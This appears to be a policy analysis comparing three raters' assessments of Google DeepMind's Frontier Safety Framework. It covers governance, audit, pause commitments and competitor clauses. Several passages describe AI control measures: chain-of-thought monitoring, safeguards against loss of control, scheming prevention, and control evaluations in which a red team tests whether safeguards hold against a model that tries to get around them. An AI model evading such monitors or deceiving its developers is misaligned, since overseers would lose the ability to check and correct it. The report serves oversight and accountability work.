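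Stelling and colleagues accept that this may reflect honest uncertainty, because effective safeguards against loss of control remain an open research problem. But they want companies to set technical milestones and explain how they expect to meet them before the safeguards become necessary. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon each got 25% for their plans, the highest score. OpenAI's advantage comes from listing what its safeguards would have to establish, for example that a model can't carry out tasks by itself. It got 50% on that criterion, and Google got 10%.

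SaferAI may have given Google slightly too much credit here. It quotes Google as believing that an automated monitor "is an effective mitigation", but version 3.0 describes it only as "one possible mitigation". In its notes on risk modelling, SaferAI quotes weaker wording than version 3.0 uses, with CCLs that "can be determined" rather than "are determined". Like the remark about persuasion, both quotations probably come from an earlier version of the framework. The mismatches don't consistently favour or penalise Google, but they are a reason to check SaferAI's notes against the current text before relying on any single mark.

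The Future of Life Institute lists the framework's coverage of misalignment among Google's signs of progress. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind no longer calls this work illustrative, and it commits to periodic risk assessments once a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness TCL. However, it would still add chain-of-thought monitoring only if the assessment found the risk from internal use unacceptable without further safeguards, and the framework doesn't define "unacceptable".

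## What raters say about decision authority, audits and pausing

Google DeepMind's framework doesn't define "acceptable" risk, so it matters a great deal who makes that judgment, but the framework doesn't say who does. This omission helps explain why SaferAI rated Google 12% for governance, compared with 35% for OpenAI and 49% for Anthropic.

Stelling and colleagues divide governance into six parts:

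| Part | Weight | Google DeepMind | Median | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 13% | 29% | 44% | 28% | 54% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 14% | 14% | 39% | 48% | 25% |
| Audit | 20% | 10% | 11% | 50% | 25% | 58% |
| Oversight | 20% | 5% | 3% | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| Culture | 10% | 12% | 18% | 63% | 20% | 47% |
| Transparency | 5% | 28% | 37% | 72% | 53% | 72% |

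(The medians follow from the twelve companies' published marks.)

Google is close to the median on advice, audit and oversight, where most companies do badly. It falls furthest behind the typical company on decision-making, which also carries the most weight. Its 37-point gap with Anthropic is spread more widely, with oversight accounting for about 9 points and audit and decision-making for about 8 each.

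The marks for individual practices show what Google's framework lacks:

| Practice | Google DeepMind | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Management risk committee | 0% | G42, 90% |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 10% | OpenAI, 90% |
| People who can challenge management | 0% | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% |
| Board risk committee | 0% | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |
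| Internal audit | 10% | Microsoft, 50% |
| External audit | 10% | G42, 90% |
| Public description of governance | 10% | Microsoft, 90% |
| Sharing information with peers and governments | 50% | Anthropic and G42, 90% |

### Who decides and who can object

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) leaves release decisions to an unnamed "appropriate governance function", as did *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), which SaferAI scored. SaferAI gave Google 50% for this procedure because the steps are fairly clear, but who decides and on what grounds is not. Six companies got 75%. Google scored zero on naming someone responsible for each risk and on explaining how staff should escalate an incident.

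Even the 50% may be too high, because one sentence that SaferAI quotes in support describes a requirement that Google later dropped. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) required governance bodies to approve a response plan whenever a model crossed an alert threshold. In version 3.0, Google removed that requirement and the names of three councils that could give the approval. SaferAI still praises the three councils in its summary of Google's strengths, although it gives Google only 10% for an advisory committee.

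The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant training and release decisions and makes sure the policy has enough resources. SaferAI limited the score to 75% because it couldn't tell whether the officer makes the decisions or advises the people who do. The distinction matters because someone who shares responsibility for a decision is badly placed to challenge it.

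OpenAI separates the two jobs more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the risk that remains after safeguards, then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders. But the leaders can decide without the group, so SaferAI gave OpenAI only 50% for having people who can challenge management. A committee of OpenAI's board can demand information and reverse a decision.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) Summer 2026 index finds it unclear which internal body at Google "can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". It recommends clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Google had answered FLI's survey, which includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, so the panel could draw on more than the published framework.

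A GovAI researcher similarly points out in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the new version has a short governance section but doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Google DeepMind would not pass FLI's test by bringing back the three council names, because version 2.0 never said whether executives could overrule the councils. Anthropic would have struggled to pass too, since the policy that SaferAI scored left the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Among the twelve companies, only OpenAI and Naver clearly give a board-level body the power to overrule executives or make the final decision.

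Google is not unusual in leaving executives in charge. Its framework is worse than Anthropic's or OpenAI's mainly because it doesn't specify which executives decide or who advises them. If Google released a model that later caused severe harm, readers of the framework couldn't tell who had accepted the risk.

### Who audits

Google promises to assess at least once a year whether it has followed its framework, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the assessment. The framework doesn't say who carries it out or how independent they are, so SaferAI gave Google 10% for internal audit. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, got zero. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's independent internal audit, though SaferAI couldn't tell whether those auditors examine AI risks or only compliance with procedures.

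For external audit, Google got 10% for saying that it may involve outside experts "as needed". The GovAI researcher makes the same criticism of version 3.1, which doesn't say when outsiders would take part, what role they would have or what information they would receive. Three competitors promise more:

- **G42 (90%)**, whose framework SaferAI helped write, commits to annual external audits of its compliance.
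- **Anthropic (75%)** commits to a third-party review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".
- **OpenAI (50%)** requires outside checks of its security and stress tests of its safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework as a whole.

If Google matched G42 on external audit and OpenAI on board oversight, its overall SaferAI score would rise by about four points, tying it with G42 for third place. No other governance changes would raise its score as much, because each criterion makes up 2.5% of the total. An executive risk officer like Anthropic's would add only about 0.6 points.

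However, an annual compliance audit would be less useful at Google than the score suggests. The auditor could confirm that a review took place and that someone wrote a safety case. But without a standard for acceptable risk, the auditor would have little basis for saying that Google had accepted too much. The auditor could assess that only if Google defined its limits or let the auditor judge the risk independently.

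### Who outside Google is told

Google DeepMind says it "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities if a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The information may include test results and plans for safeguards. SaferAI gave Google 50% for sharing information with governments and other companies, because Google lists what it might share but is vague about the recipients. OpenAI got 10%, and this is one of the few governance criteria on which Google scored higher than OpenAI.

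Google's condition for telling a government about a model is very narrow, because the model's remaining risk must be both unmitigated and material. Google would probably not describe a risk that way once its reviewers had accepted it. Governments would then hear only about models that Google considered too dangerous, and perhaps not even those, since Google promises only to "aim" to tell them. Anthropic's policy had a much clearer condition. Anthropic committed to notifying the US government whenever a model needed stronger protection than the company's standard second tier, even if that protection was already in place.

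Google also scored 25% for telling the public about its risks. The framework lists the capabilities that Google tracks but doesn't commit Google to publishing the results of its assessments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI each scored 75%.

### What Google has said about pausing

SaferAI scores pause commitments under risk analysis and evaluation rather than under governance. Google got 10%, the same as Naver and ahead of only Cohere. SaferAI objects that Google requires a review before release but makes no clear promise to stop development if its safeguards are inadequate.

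Earlier versions did mention stopping. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) said that if a model crossed a warning threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Google could therefore avoid a pause, but only if the extra protocols ensured that no model reached a critical capability level (CCL) without appropriate security, and that Google didn't deploy a model with critical capabilities without appropriate safeguards.

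In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". A pause was now one option among others, and the alternatives no longer had to achieve the same result. Version 3.0 removed the sentence, and version 3.1 did not restore it.

Over the same period, Google strengthened its pre-release checks. Version 1.0 did not name a body that had to approve a release. Under version 2.0, a model could go into general release only after a governance body accepted a safety case for every CCL the model had reached. Google DeepMind (2025) said it made this change because all critical capabilities deserved such a thorough process. Later versions extended the review to some uses inside Google.

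FLI's panel says Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios noted the panel's leanings when it reported this finding, but they matter less here than for the grades, because anyone can check the finding by comparing versions of the framework.

"Weakened" is clearly right for Google, since the framework's wording on pausing went from "would" to "may" and was then removed. "Voided" is too strong for releases, because a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) still can't go on general release until someone at Google accepts the risk. If nobody does, the release is in effect paused.

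The word fits development better. Google explicitly says that it doesn't require deployment safeguards for further development. It does require adequate security, but it can decide what is adequate. If a model's security fell short of that standard, Google would not consider the model's risk acceptable for further development, which implies that work on it should stop. The framework doesn't state this or specify who would give the order.

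Google also signed the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Deleting a sentence from the framework doesn't cancel that promise, but without a defined limit, outsiders would find it hard to show that Google had broken the promise.

The timing also complicates the panel's criticism. Google removed the framework's last sentence about pausing in September 2025, before the panel gave the framework its highest grade so far in FLI's Winter 2025 edition. The panel may have noticed the removal later or come to consider it more important, but version 3.1 did not retreat further on pausing. The removal is also easy to miss, and Stelling and colleagues don't include it in their list of five ways in which version 3.0 weakened version 2.0.

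### Pausing at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

No company got more than 50% from SaferAI for its pause commitment:

| Company | Mark | What the policy said | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | It would pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording on models already in use |
| OpenAI | 50% | It would "halt further development" at its Critical threshold | No commitment to withdraw a released model |
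| Meta | 50% | It would stop development if safeguards failed | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | 50% | It "may" temporarily shut down a system | xAI can choose not to |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | Reviewers must accept the risk before release | No promise to stop development |

xAI's mark is hard to square with SaferAI's rule that "may" scores lower than "will". If xAI deserves 50%, the sentence in Google's version 2.0 would have deserved about as much. Restoring it and getting that mark would add 1.3 points to Google's overall score.

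Anthropic's retreat is the clearest of the four. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, so the 50% in the table is out of date. Anthropic had more to give up than Google, whose first framework already allowed alternatives to a pause. But Anthropic explained its decision at length in public, and Stelling and colleagues cite that explanation as proof that companies can be open about such changes. FLI advises both companies to reverse course.

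SaferAI found that OpenAI still promised to halt development at its highest threshold, but had added a clause, absent from its first framework, that allows it to take competitors' behaviour into account. This supports FLI's claim that OpenAI weakened its pledge, but not that it abandoned it.

The case against Meta is the least clear. SaferAI praised Meta for committing to stop development and for having a process to decide when. FLI includes Meta among the four companies that retreated, but doesn't specify in its executive summary which commitment Meta changed. The condition that a model must "uniquely enable" a threat is a serious loophole, since Meta's model could stop meeting it once a competitor releases a similar one, but SaferAI had already found that condition in the policy it praised.

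### Clauses that depend on competitors

Google DeepMind writes that its safeguards would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This claim is about how much good the safeguards would do, and by itself it doesn't excuse Google from using them. The exemptions are the two described earlier, which let Google match the weaker security of comparable models elsewhere and let its reviewers count a competitor's weaker safeguards in favour of a release.

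These exemptions have grown. The main text of version 1.0 contained neither. Version 2.0 allowed Google to adjust its recommended security if a model was no more capable than other widely available models, but only if those models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 dropped this requirement, and the other models now need only be publicly available and have weaker security. It also added the comparison with competitors to release decisions.

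Stelling and colleagues lowered Google's mark for risk tolerance because its framework allows comparison with competitors' models in release decisions, and said that version 2.0 had no such provision. That is correct for releases, but version 2.0 did have a comparison clause for security, and the change to that clause may matter more. Version 2.0 excluded a competitor's model from the comparison if there was evidence that it had contributed to severe harm. Now Google could cite such a model's weak security as a reason to lower its own.

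Google doesn't list competitors' models among the factors it uses to judge deployment safeguards against ML R&D and misalignment risks. This is sensible, because a model that could undermine human control inside Google would be no safer if another company had an equally dangerous one.

The main argument for competitor clauses is that a careful company may achieve little by holding back while others go ahead. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, which Google helped found, for the related point that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But they also cite researchers who worry that companies will follow each other towards lower standards. Both concerns are reasonable, and no company can resolve them alone.

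A company can, however, be open about using such a clause. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had gone ahead without equivalent ones, but Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. Google attaches no such conditions, so it could rely on a competitor's lower standards without telling anyone. If Google had to disclose each use of the clause, it could still respond to competitors, and outsiders could see whether standards were slipping.

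The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Anthropic and OpenAI have all said they would support a pause, but it describes their statements as heavily conditional. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to pause together on identical and verifiable terms, and none of the three companies has offered to pause first.

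### Whether Google's internal governance is stronger

Google's best defence is that its internal governance may be much better than its framework shows. Stelling and colleagues accept that this is possible for any company they scored. They note that Google has "a large number of councils" advising management on AI risk, but gave it 10% because the framework doesn't name them. Google DeepMind describes its governance as "well-established and comprehensive", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and clearly assigned responsibilities.

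Google published a detailed safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, although its framework doesn't commit it to publishing such results. Because Google does more than its framework promises in at least this one area, its low governance score is weak evidence that nobody there reviews dangerous models carefully.

But this defence leaves open FLI's question about who can stop a release. A company can have many councils and still let executives overrule all of them. Google could settle the matter without revealing technical secrets by publishing the councils' powers and how often they have delayed or blocked a model. A record of decisions would be more convincing than another description of the structure.

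## Why the verdicts differ

SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and AI Lab Watch have all rated the same five companies. They agree on which is best and which is worst. Most of their disagreement is about Google DeepMind, which comes second, third or fourth depending on the rater.

| Company | SaferAI, December 2025 | FLI, Summer 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 2.66 (1st) | 27% (1st) |
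| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 2.01 (3rd) | 21% (2nd) |
| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 1.32 (4th) | 5% (4th) |
| xAI | 16% (5th) | 0.65 (5th) | 3% (5th) |

(The places count only these five companies.)

The three raters agree on the order of eight of the ten possible pairs among the five companies. Both disagreements involve Google DeepMind. SaferAI places it just behind Meta, and AI Lab Watch places it ahead of OpenAI.

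### How closely the rankings match

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For five companies, it is 1 minus one-twentieth of the sum of the squared differences between each company's places in the two orderings. SaferAI's and FLI's orderings differ only in that Google DeepMind and Meta swap adjacent places, so their correlation is 1 − (1 + 1)/20 = 0.9.

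| Raters compared | Latest ratings | Ratings from July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI and FLI | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| FLI and AI Lab Watch | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Five companies are too few for these correlations to show much, even though they look high. There are only 120 ways to order five companies, so two raters who ranked them at random would reach a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time and 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Tiny differences in score can also change the correlation. The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition put xAI 0.07 points ahead of Meta, and using that order lowers the institute's correlation with SaferAI from 0.9 to 0.7.

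Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. Google DeepMind trails Meta by one point in SaferAI's rating and leads it by 16 in AI Lab Watch's. Google's score is 59% of Anthropic's in SaferAI's rating and about three-quarters of it in FLI's and AI Lab Watch's. Meta's score is 62% of Anthropic's in SaferAI's rating, half in FLI's and about a sixth in AI Lab Watch's. So the raters disagree more about Meta than about Google, and Google's fourth place results as much from SaferAI's relatively high opinion of Meta's framework as from its low opinion of Google's.

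### Version and date

The three ratings in the first table cover different versions of Google's framework (2.0 for AI Lab Watch, 3.0 for SaferAI and 3.1 for FLI), but this doesn't explain the disagreement. In July 2025, when version 2.0 was current, all three raters published within five days of each other, and Google DeepMind still came fourth, third and second.

The dates of the ratings matter more for some of the other companies. FLI's latest edition covers version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy and a new Meta framework from April 2026, which adds loss of control as a risk area and sorts risks into three tiers. SaferAI's December 2025 ratings predate both, so comparing the two raters on Meta partly means comparing two different documents.

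### Documents and conduct

The raters disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta mostly because they assess different things. Meta's published framework scores slightly better than Google's on SaferAI's criteria, but AI Lab Watch found little sign at Meta of the practices it looks for. It gave Meta 1% for risk assessment and zero in four of its seven categories. It gave Google 29% for risk assessment, which accounts for nearly half of Google's lead over Meta.

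FLI's grades show the same split within a single index. In the Summer 2026 edition, Google DeepMind leads Meta by only one grade step each on safety frameworks and governance, but by two on existential safety, three on risk assessment, and four each on current harms and information sharing.

Stelling and colleagues similarly say their ranking differs from the other two because they score explicit commitments, while the others also count things like research output and model cards. They consider the assessments complementary. They say Meta comes out ahead because it makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and gives more detail on monitoring models after release, while Google relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

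SaferAI's marks suggest that the third reason matters most. Under the July 2025 weights, Meta's advantage on risk modelling adds about 2.8 points to its overall lead, but Google offsets about 2.6 of those by covering known risks better. Monitoring counts towards risk treatment, where Google beats Meta by seven points. Meta's biggest net gain comes from risk analysis and evaluation, where it scores 27% to Google's 21%, adding 1.5 points to its overall lead. That dimension includes risk tolerance, for which Meta describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, while Google leaves "severe" and "acceptable" undefined.

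Each rater handles vague wording differently. SaferAI has a rule that "may" scores lower than "will". FLI leaves the matter to its reviewers, who objected that Google's decision-making authority was unclear. AI Lab Watch mainly scores what a company does, so a noncommittal sentence doesn't lower the score if the company acts anyway. Stein-Perlman also criticised Google's soft language, but mostly in his essays. Google's cautious drafting therefore hurts its rating most under SaferAI's method.

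Google DeepMind complained to TIME that the July 2025 ratings left out some of its safety work. This complaint applies more to SaferAI's method than to FLI's. FLI counted safety research and had invited companies to supply information that wasn't public, but Google didn't answer FLI's survey for that edition.

### Credit for research

The raters also disagree about the order of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One possible explanation is how much weight they give to research. SaferAI gives no marks for published research. In FLI's index, research and support for outside researchers would make up about 8% of the overall score if reviewers weighed every indicator in the relevant domain evenly. AI Lab Watch gives them 14%. Google ranks higher where these count for more, placing fourth with SaferAI, third with FLI and second with AI Lab Watch.

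AI Lab Watch publishes its weights, so anyone can test this by removing categories and rescaling the rest. Without "boosting safety research" and "planning", 80% of the original weight remains:

- **Google DeepMind:** (7.83 + 1.68 + 0.48 + 0.60 + 1.04) / 0.80 = 14.5
- **OpenAI:** (8.64 + 0.42 + 0.60 + 0 + 2.56) / 0.80 = 15.3

(The numbers in brackets are the companies' weighted points for risk assessment, scheming, misuse, security and information sharing.)

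| Company | All seven categories | Without research | Without research and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27.5% | 20.9% | 21.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 21.0% | 15.3% | 14.5% |
| OpenAI | 17.4% | 14.2% | 15.3% |
| Meta | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| xAI | 2.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |

Google DeepMind still leads OpenAI by about one point when research is excluded, and it loses second place only when planning is excluded too. Anthropic stays well ahead in every version.

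Research also does not explain why AI Lab Watch rates Google so far above Meta. Meta earned most of its few points from research. Without those points it falls to last place, and Google still leads it by almost 14 points. Because Meta falls, removing the two categories does not bring AI Lab Watch's ranking closer to SaferAI's overall. The two raters now agree that OpenAI is ahead of Google, but they no longer agree about Meta and xAI, and the correlation stays at 0.7. The new order is identical to FLI's in both 2025 editions.

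Whether research should count depends on what the reader wants to know. Safety research that competitors can use may reduce the risk from everyone's models, which is a good reason to give Google credit for it, but it is less relevant to whether Google would hold back a dangerous model. Either way, the test is a reason to give little weight to Google's second place.

A second explanation for the OpenAI result is that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) assessed more topics than AI Lab Watch, which largely accounts for their different overall rankings at the same date. In the July 2025 edition of FLI's index, OpenAI's largest leads over Google DeepMind were in current harms, safety frameworks and governance, at two grade steps each, and AI Lab Watch has no matching category for any of these. On existential safety, which covers much the same topics as AI Lab Watch's categories for scheming, research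 and planning, FLI's panel also rated Google higher, giving it a D- and OpenAI an F. Both raters put OpenAI slightly ahead on risk assessment.

That may no longer be true. By Summer 2026, OpenAI had a D+ for existential safety and Google had a D. AI Lab Watch had stopped scoring companies by then, so it is unclear whether Stein-Perlman would have made the same change.

### Fixed weights and panel judgment

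Different questions can't explain everything, because SaferAI and FLI also disagree when they rate the same documents. FLI's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four headings, so it is the closest thing to a second opinion on SaferAI's scores:

| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | FLI frameworks, Summer 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | FLI frameworks, Winter 2025 | FLI frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
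| Anthropic | 35% | C | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 22% | D+ | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 18% | D+ | 16% | D+ | D |

In the summer of 2025 the two raters agreed almost perfectly. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI close together at the top and the other three companies close together well below. After version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework came out, the raters disagreed substantively about its quality. FLI's panel moved Google DeepMind into the top group, three grade steps above Meta, while SaferAI kept it at 20%, one percentage point below Meta and 14 below Anthropic.

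Different weights could explain some of the disagreement. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, while FLI's reviewers can weight the headings however they like. In SaferAI's marks, Google beats Meta only on risk treatment, so a reviewer who gave that dimension about a third of the weight and split the rest evenly would put Google ahead. The reviewer who told FLI they emphasised treatment and governance could reach the same result. With 35% for each of those and 15% for each of the other two, Google gets 20.1% and Meta 19.8%.

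But no choice of weights for the four dimensions would put Google more than seven points ahead of Meta, or level with OpenAI. Some reviewers must have judged the text itself more favourably than SaferAI did. One likely reason is that SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, while a panellist can also judge whether the process is good. In Summer 2026 the panel called Google's use of RAND's security levels sound. It praised Meta's threat modelling but found Meta's coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate. Meta's new framework discloses no performance thresholds for those risks. Meta could earn high marks for describing scenarios and still get a lower grade from a reviewer who thought it had neglected one of the worst dangers.

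FLI gave every panellist the evidence for all six domains, so a reviewer grading Google's framework also had the company's testing record and survey answers. A reviewer who thinks well of a company's conduct may read its promises more generously, which could be one reason the verdicts differ. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

SaferAI's scores are better evidence of what Google has committed to, because anyone can check each mark against the text. FLI's grades are more useful for judging whether those commitments are sensible, but readers have to trust the panel's judgment.

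### How independent the raters are

The raters borrow from each other. FLI bases its safety frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and its existential safety domain partly on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. FLI's July 2025 report even included framework grades that SaferAI had produced, according to Hardin. FLI's and SaferAI's results matched best in that edition. FLI's panel may have followed SaferAI's lead, or both may have read the same documents in the same way.

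SaferAI also draws on AI Lab Watch, which it cites for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

The borrowing does not explain why the rankings are similar. If FLI dropped both the safety frameworks and existential safety domains from its Summer 2026 edition, the five companies would stay in the same order, given any domain scores consistent with the published letter grades.

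A bigger concern is that all three raters rely heavily on what companies disclose, and none can inspect Google's internal decisions. SaferAI and FLI both complain that nobody can tell who at Google can stop a release, but they are responding to the same missing information. Their agreement is therefore not much stronger evidence of weak internal controls than a single complaint would be, though it does confirm that Google's public account is unclear.

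### Where all three agree

All three raters put Anthropic first, OpenAI ahead of Meta, and xAI last of the five. They also agree that no company is close to an adequate standard. The best results are 34%, a C+ and 27%. The raters agree partly because they share an outlook. The founders of all three projects started them because they worry about catastrophic risks from AI and want companies to do much more about them.

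The raters also agree that Google DeepMind is less open than Anthropic. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both gave it less than half of Anthropic's mark for openness, and FLI graded it two steps lower.

Security is one of Google's relative strengths. SaferAI gave Google the highest mark for stating security goals, and FLI's panel praised the same part of the framework. AI Lab Watch also ranked Google first for security, though with a very low mark.

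Google also does comparatively well on loss of control. It came first for preventing scheming in AI Lab Watch's scorecard and second for its measures against loss of control in SaferAI's. FLI gave it only a D for existential safety, but that was the third-best grade among the nine companies.

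## What Google changed after the ratings

Google has revised its framework twice since SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published their July 2025 ratings, and it has started answering FLI's survey. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation and a lower tier of thresholds, both of which SaferAI had marked it down for lacking. Google has changed little or become vaguer on who decides, when to pause and how much harm is acceptable. New laws explain most of the revisions better than the ratings do.

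### FLI's 2025 recommendations

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute made four recommendations to Google DeepMind, which it thought would take "relatively modest effort". Three of them asked Google to catch up with OpenAI, which had just overtaken it in the index. OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, assessed its models before adding safeguards, and disclosed more about outside testing. A year later, FLI's summary of its Summer 2026 edition doesn't show that Google had clearly met any of the four:

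| Recommendation, July 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Unclear: FLI no longer asks for it, but doesn't list it as progress either |
| Publish test results for models without safeguards | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Improve coordination between DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team | Not met: FLI makes a similar request in stronger terms |
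| Disclose more about third-party tests for dangerous capabilities, and invest more in them | Perhaps partly met, through Google's survey answers |

Three of the four indicators in FLI's governance domain concern whistleblowing. Google received a C- in that domain in both of the last two editions. The governance section that Google added to its framework in April 2026 mentions "escalation procedures" but no protection for staff who report a problem.

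The request about safeguards matters because a model with safety training may refuse dangerous questions that it could answer. Testing it can therefore underestimate what someone would get from it after stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says it seeks to give models suitable tools and computing power during tests, but it doesn't commit to testing them without safety training or to publishing the results.

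FLI now criticizes Google more sharply on policy. It asks Google to align its public-policy positions with its leaders' safety commitments, and says that reassuring messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match the companies' commercial conduct or their stance on legislation.

Google has since brought its risk assessors and policy staff closer together, though perhaps not in the way FLI intended. About 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, were due to leave Google DeepMind in September 2026 for the unit that handles public policy and government relations. Darth Sahara (2026) reported the move in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, for the Russian technology site iXBT. The move could make the assessors more independent of the people who build the models, but it would also put them in a unit with its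 own interest in how risky Gemini appears to governments.

The best sign of progress on outside testing is indirect. FLI raised Google's risk assessment score from 1.8 to 2.68 between its two 2025 editions, although reviewers assessed the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both times. Google answered FLI's survey, which includes six questions about external testing, only for the second edition. Those answers may explain part of the rise, and so may the change of reviewers. The framework's wording on external testing is no firmer. Version 2.0 said that Google "may use additional external evaluators", and both later versions say that it reviews external evaluations "as appropriate".

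FLI also asked every company to publish a first concrete plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Google's existential safety grade has risen only from D- to D. In 2026, FLI counted Google's monitoring commitments among the industry's constructive attempts, but its panel judged those attempts "entirely inadequate".

### What version 3.0 weakened

None of FLI's four recommendations concerned the framework, but Google published version 3.0 of it two months later. Stelling and colleagues, who assessed the new version for SaferAI, list five ways in which it was weaker than version 2.0. The two texts mostly support them:

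| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Is SaferAI right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Lists sources such as misuse incidents and continued testing | Refers to "post-market monitoring" without a list | Yes |
| Updates to safety cases | Google "will" make them | Google "may" make them "if deemed necessary" | Yes, but Google added a review step |
| Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) | Some have concrete outcomes or numbers | Most use general terms such as "severe scale" | Mostly |
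| Comparison with competitors | Can affect security levels | Can also affect release decisions | Yes, but Google removed a broader exemption |
| Governance bodies | Names three councils | Names none | Yes |

The loss on monitoring is smaller than it looks, because version 2.0 said only that Google DeepMind "should" review its safeguards periodically, using information "like" the items it listed. Some of this information also remains in version 3.0, where a safety case can consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

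The change from "will" to "may" weakens the commitment on safety cases. However, Google DeepMind promised in version 3.0, but not in version 2.0, to submit any material update of a safety case for internal review.

The capability thresholds lost the most detail. In version 2.0, the CBRN threshold referred to a "mass casualty event", and one of the two cyber thresholds required the model to cut the resources needed for a major attack at least tenfold. The other required only that a model could "drastically reduce the cost" of attacks, although SaferAI says that both had quantitative benchmarks. Version 3.0 replaced both cyber thresholds with a single one that has no number.

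Writing for Google, Flynn and colleagues said the same edit had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that most need strict safeguards. The thresholds do focus more on severe threats, because the cyber threshold that Google removed covered attacks on organisations with weak security, which are less likely to cause severe harm. But only the automation threshold is worded more precisely. It used to apply when a model could automate "the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost". Version 3.0 instead compares the model with Google's own research teams, a comparison Google can judge much more easily than the automation of an undefined pipeline.

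SaferAI's entry on competitors quotes a phrase about "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" that doesn't appear in version 3.0, although Google makes that argument in other words. The entry also overlooks an improvement Google made in version 3.0, when it deleted a broad exemption. In version 2.0, Google had warned that its adoption of the whole framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This could have excused Google from any part of the framework, so it was much broader than the exemptions about comparable models. SaferAI's summary still lists this dependency among the changes that lowered Google's score.

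Google also removed a sentence that made its AGI Safety Council responsible for periodically reviewing how the company applied the framework. Google replaced those reviews with a yearly assessment and set a deadline for it, but did not name a reviewer.

Besides the sentence about pausing, SaferAI's list leaves out the removal of guidance on models that might deceive their developers. Version 2.0 said developers should write a safety case for this risk and test it with "control evaluations", in which a red team checks whether the safeguards would hold if the model tried to get around them. Version 3.0 dropped both from its misalignment section. It did require safety cases that consider misalignment for models that reach the ML R&D thresholds, but a model could become deceptive before then.

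### Why the score stayed at 20%

SaferAI gave versions 2.0 and 3.0 the same total, 20%, despite the five weaknesses. The marks for risk identification show most of what made up for them:

| Part of the rating | July 2025, version 2.0 | December 2025, version 3.0 | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering known risks | 25% | 75% | +2.5 points |
| Justifying exclusions | 10% | 10% | None |
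| Searching for unknown risks | 0% | 0% | None |
| Risk modelling | About 25% | 13% | −1.2 points |
| The other three dimensions | | | A loss of up to about 2 points |

(The July figure for risk modelling follows from the other marks and their weights. The last row follows from the two totals, which both round to 20%.)

The gain came from coverage (50 × 0.05 = 2.5 points), most likely because the new threshold for harmful manipulation completed the set of four risk areas that SaferAI looks for.

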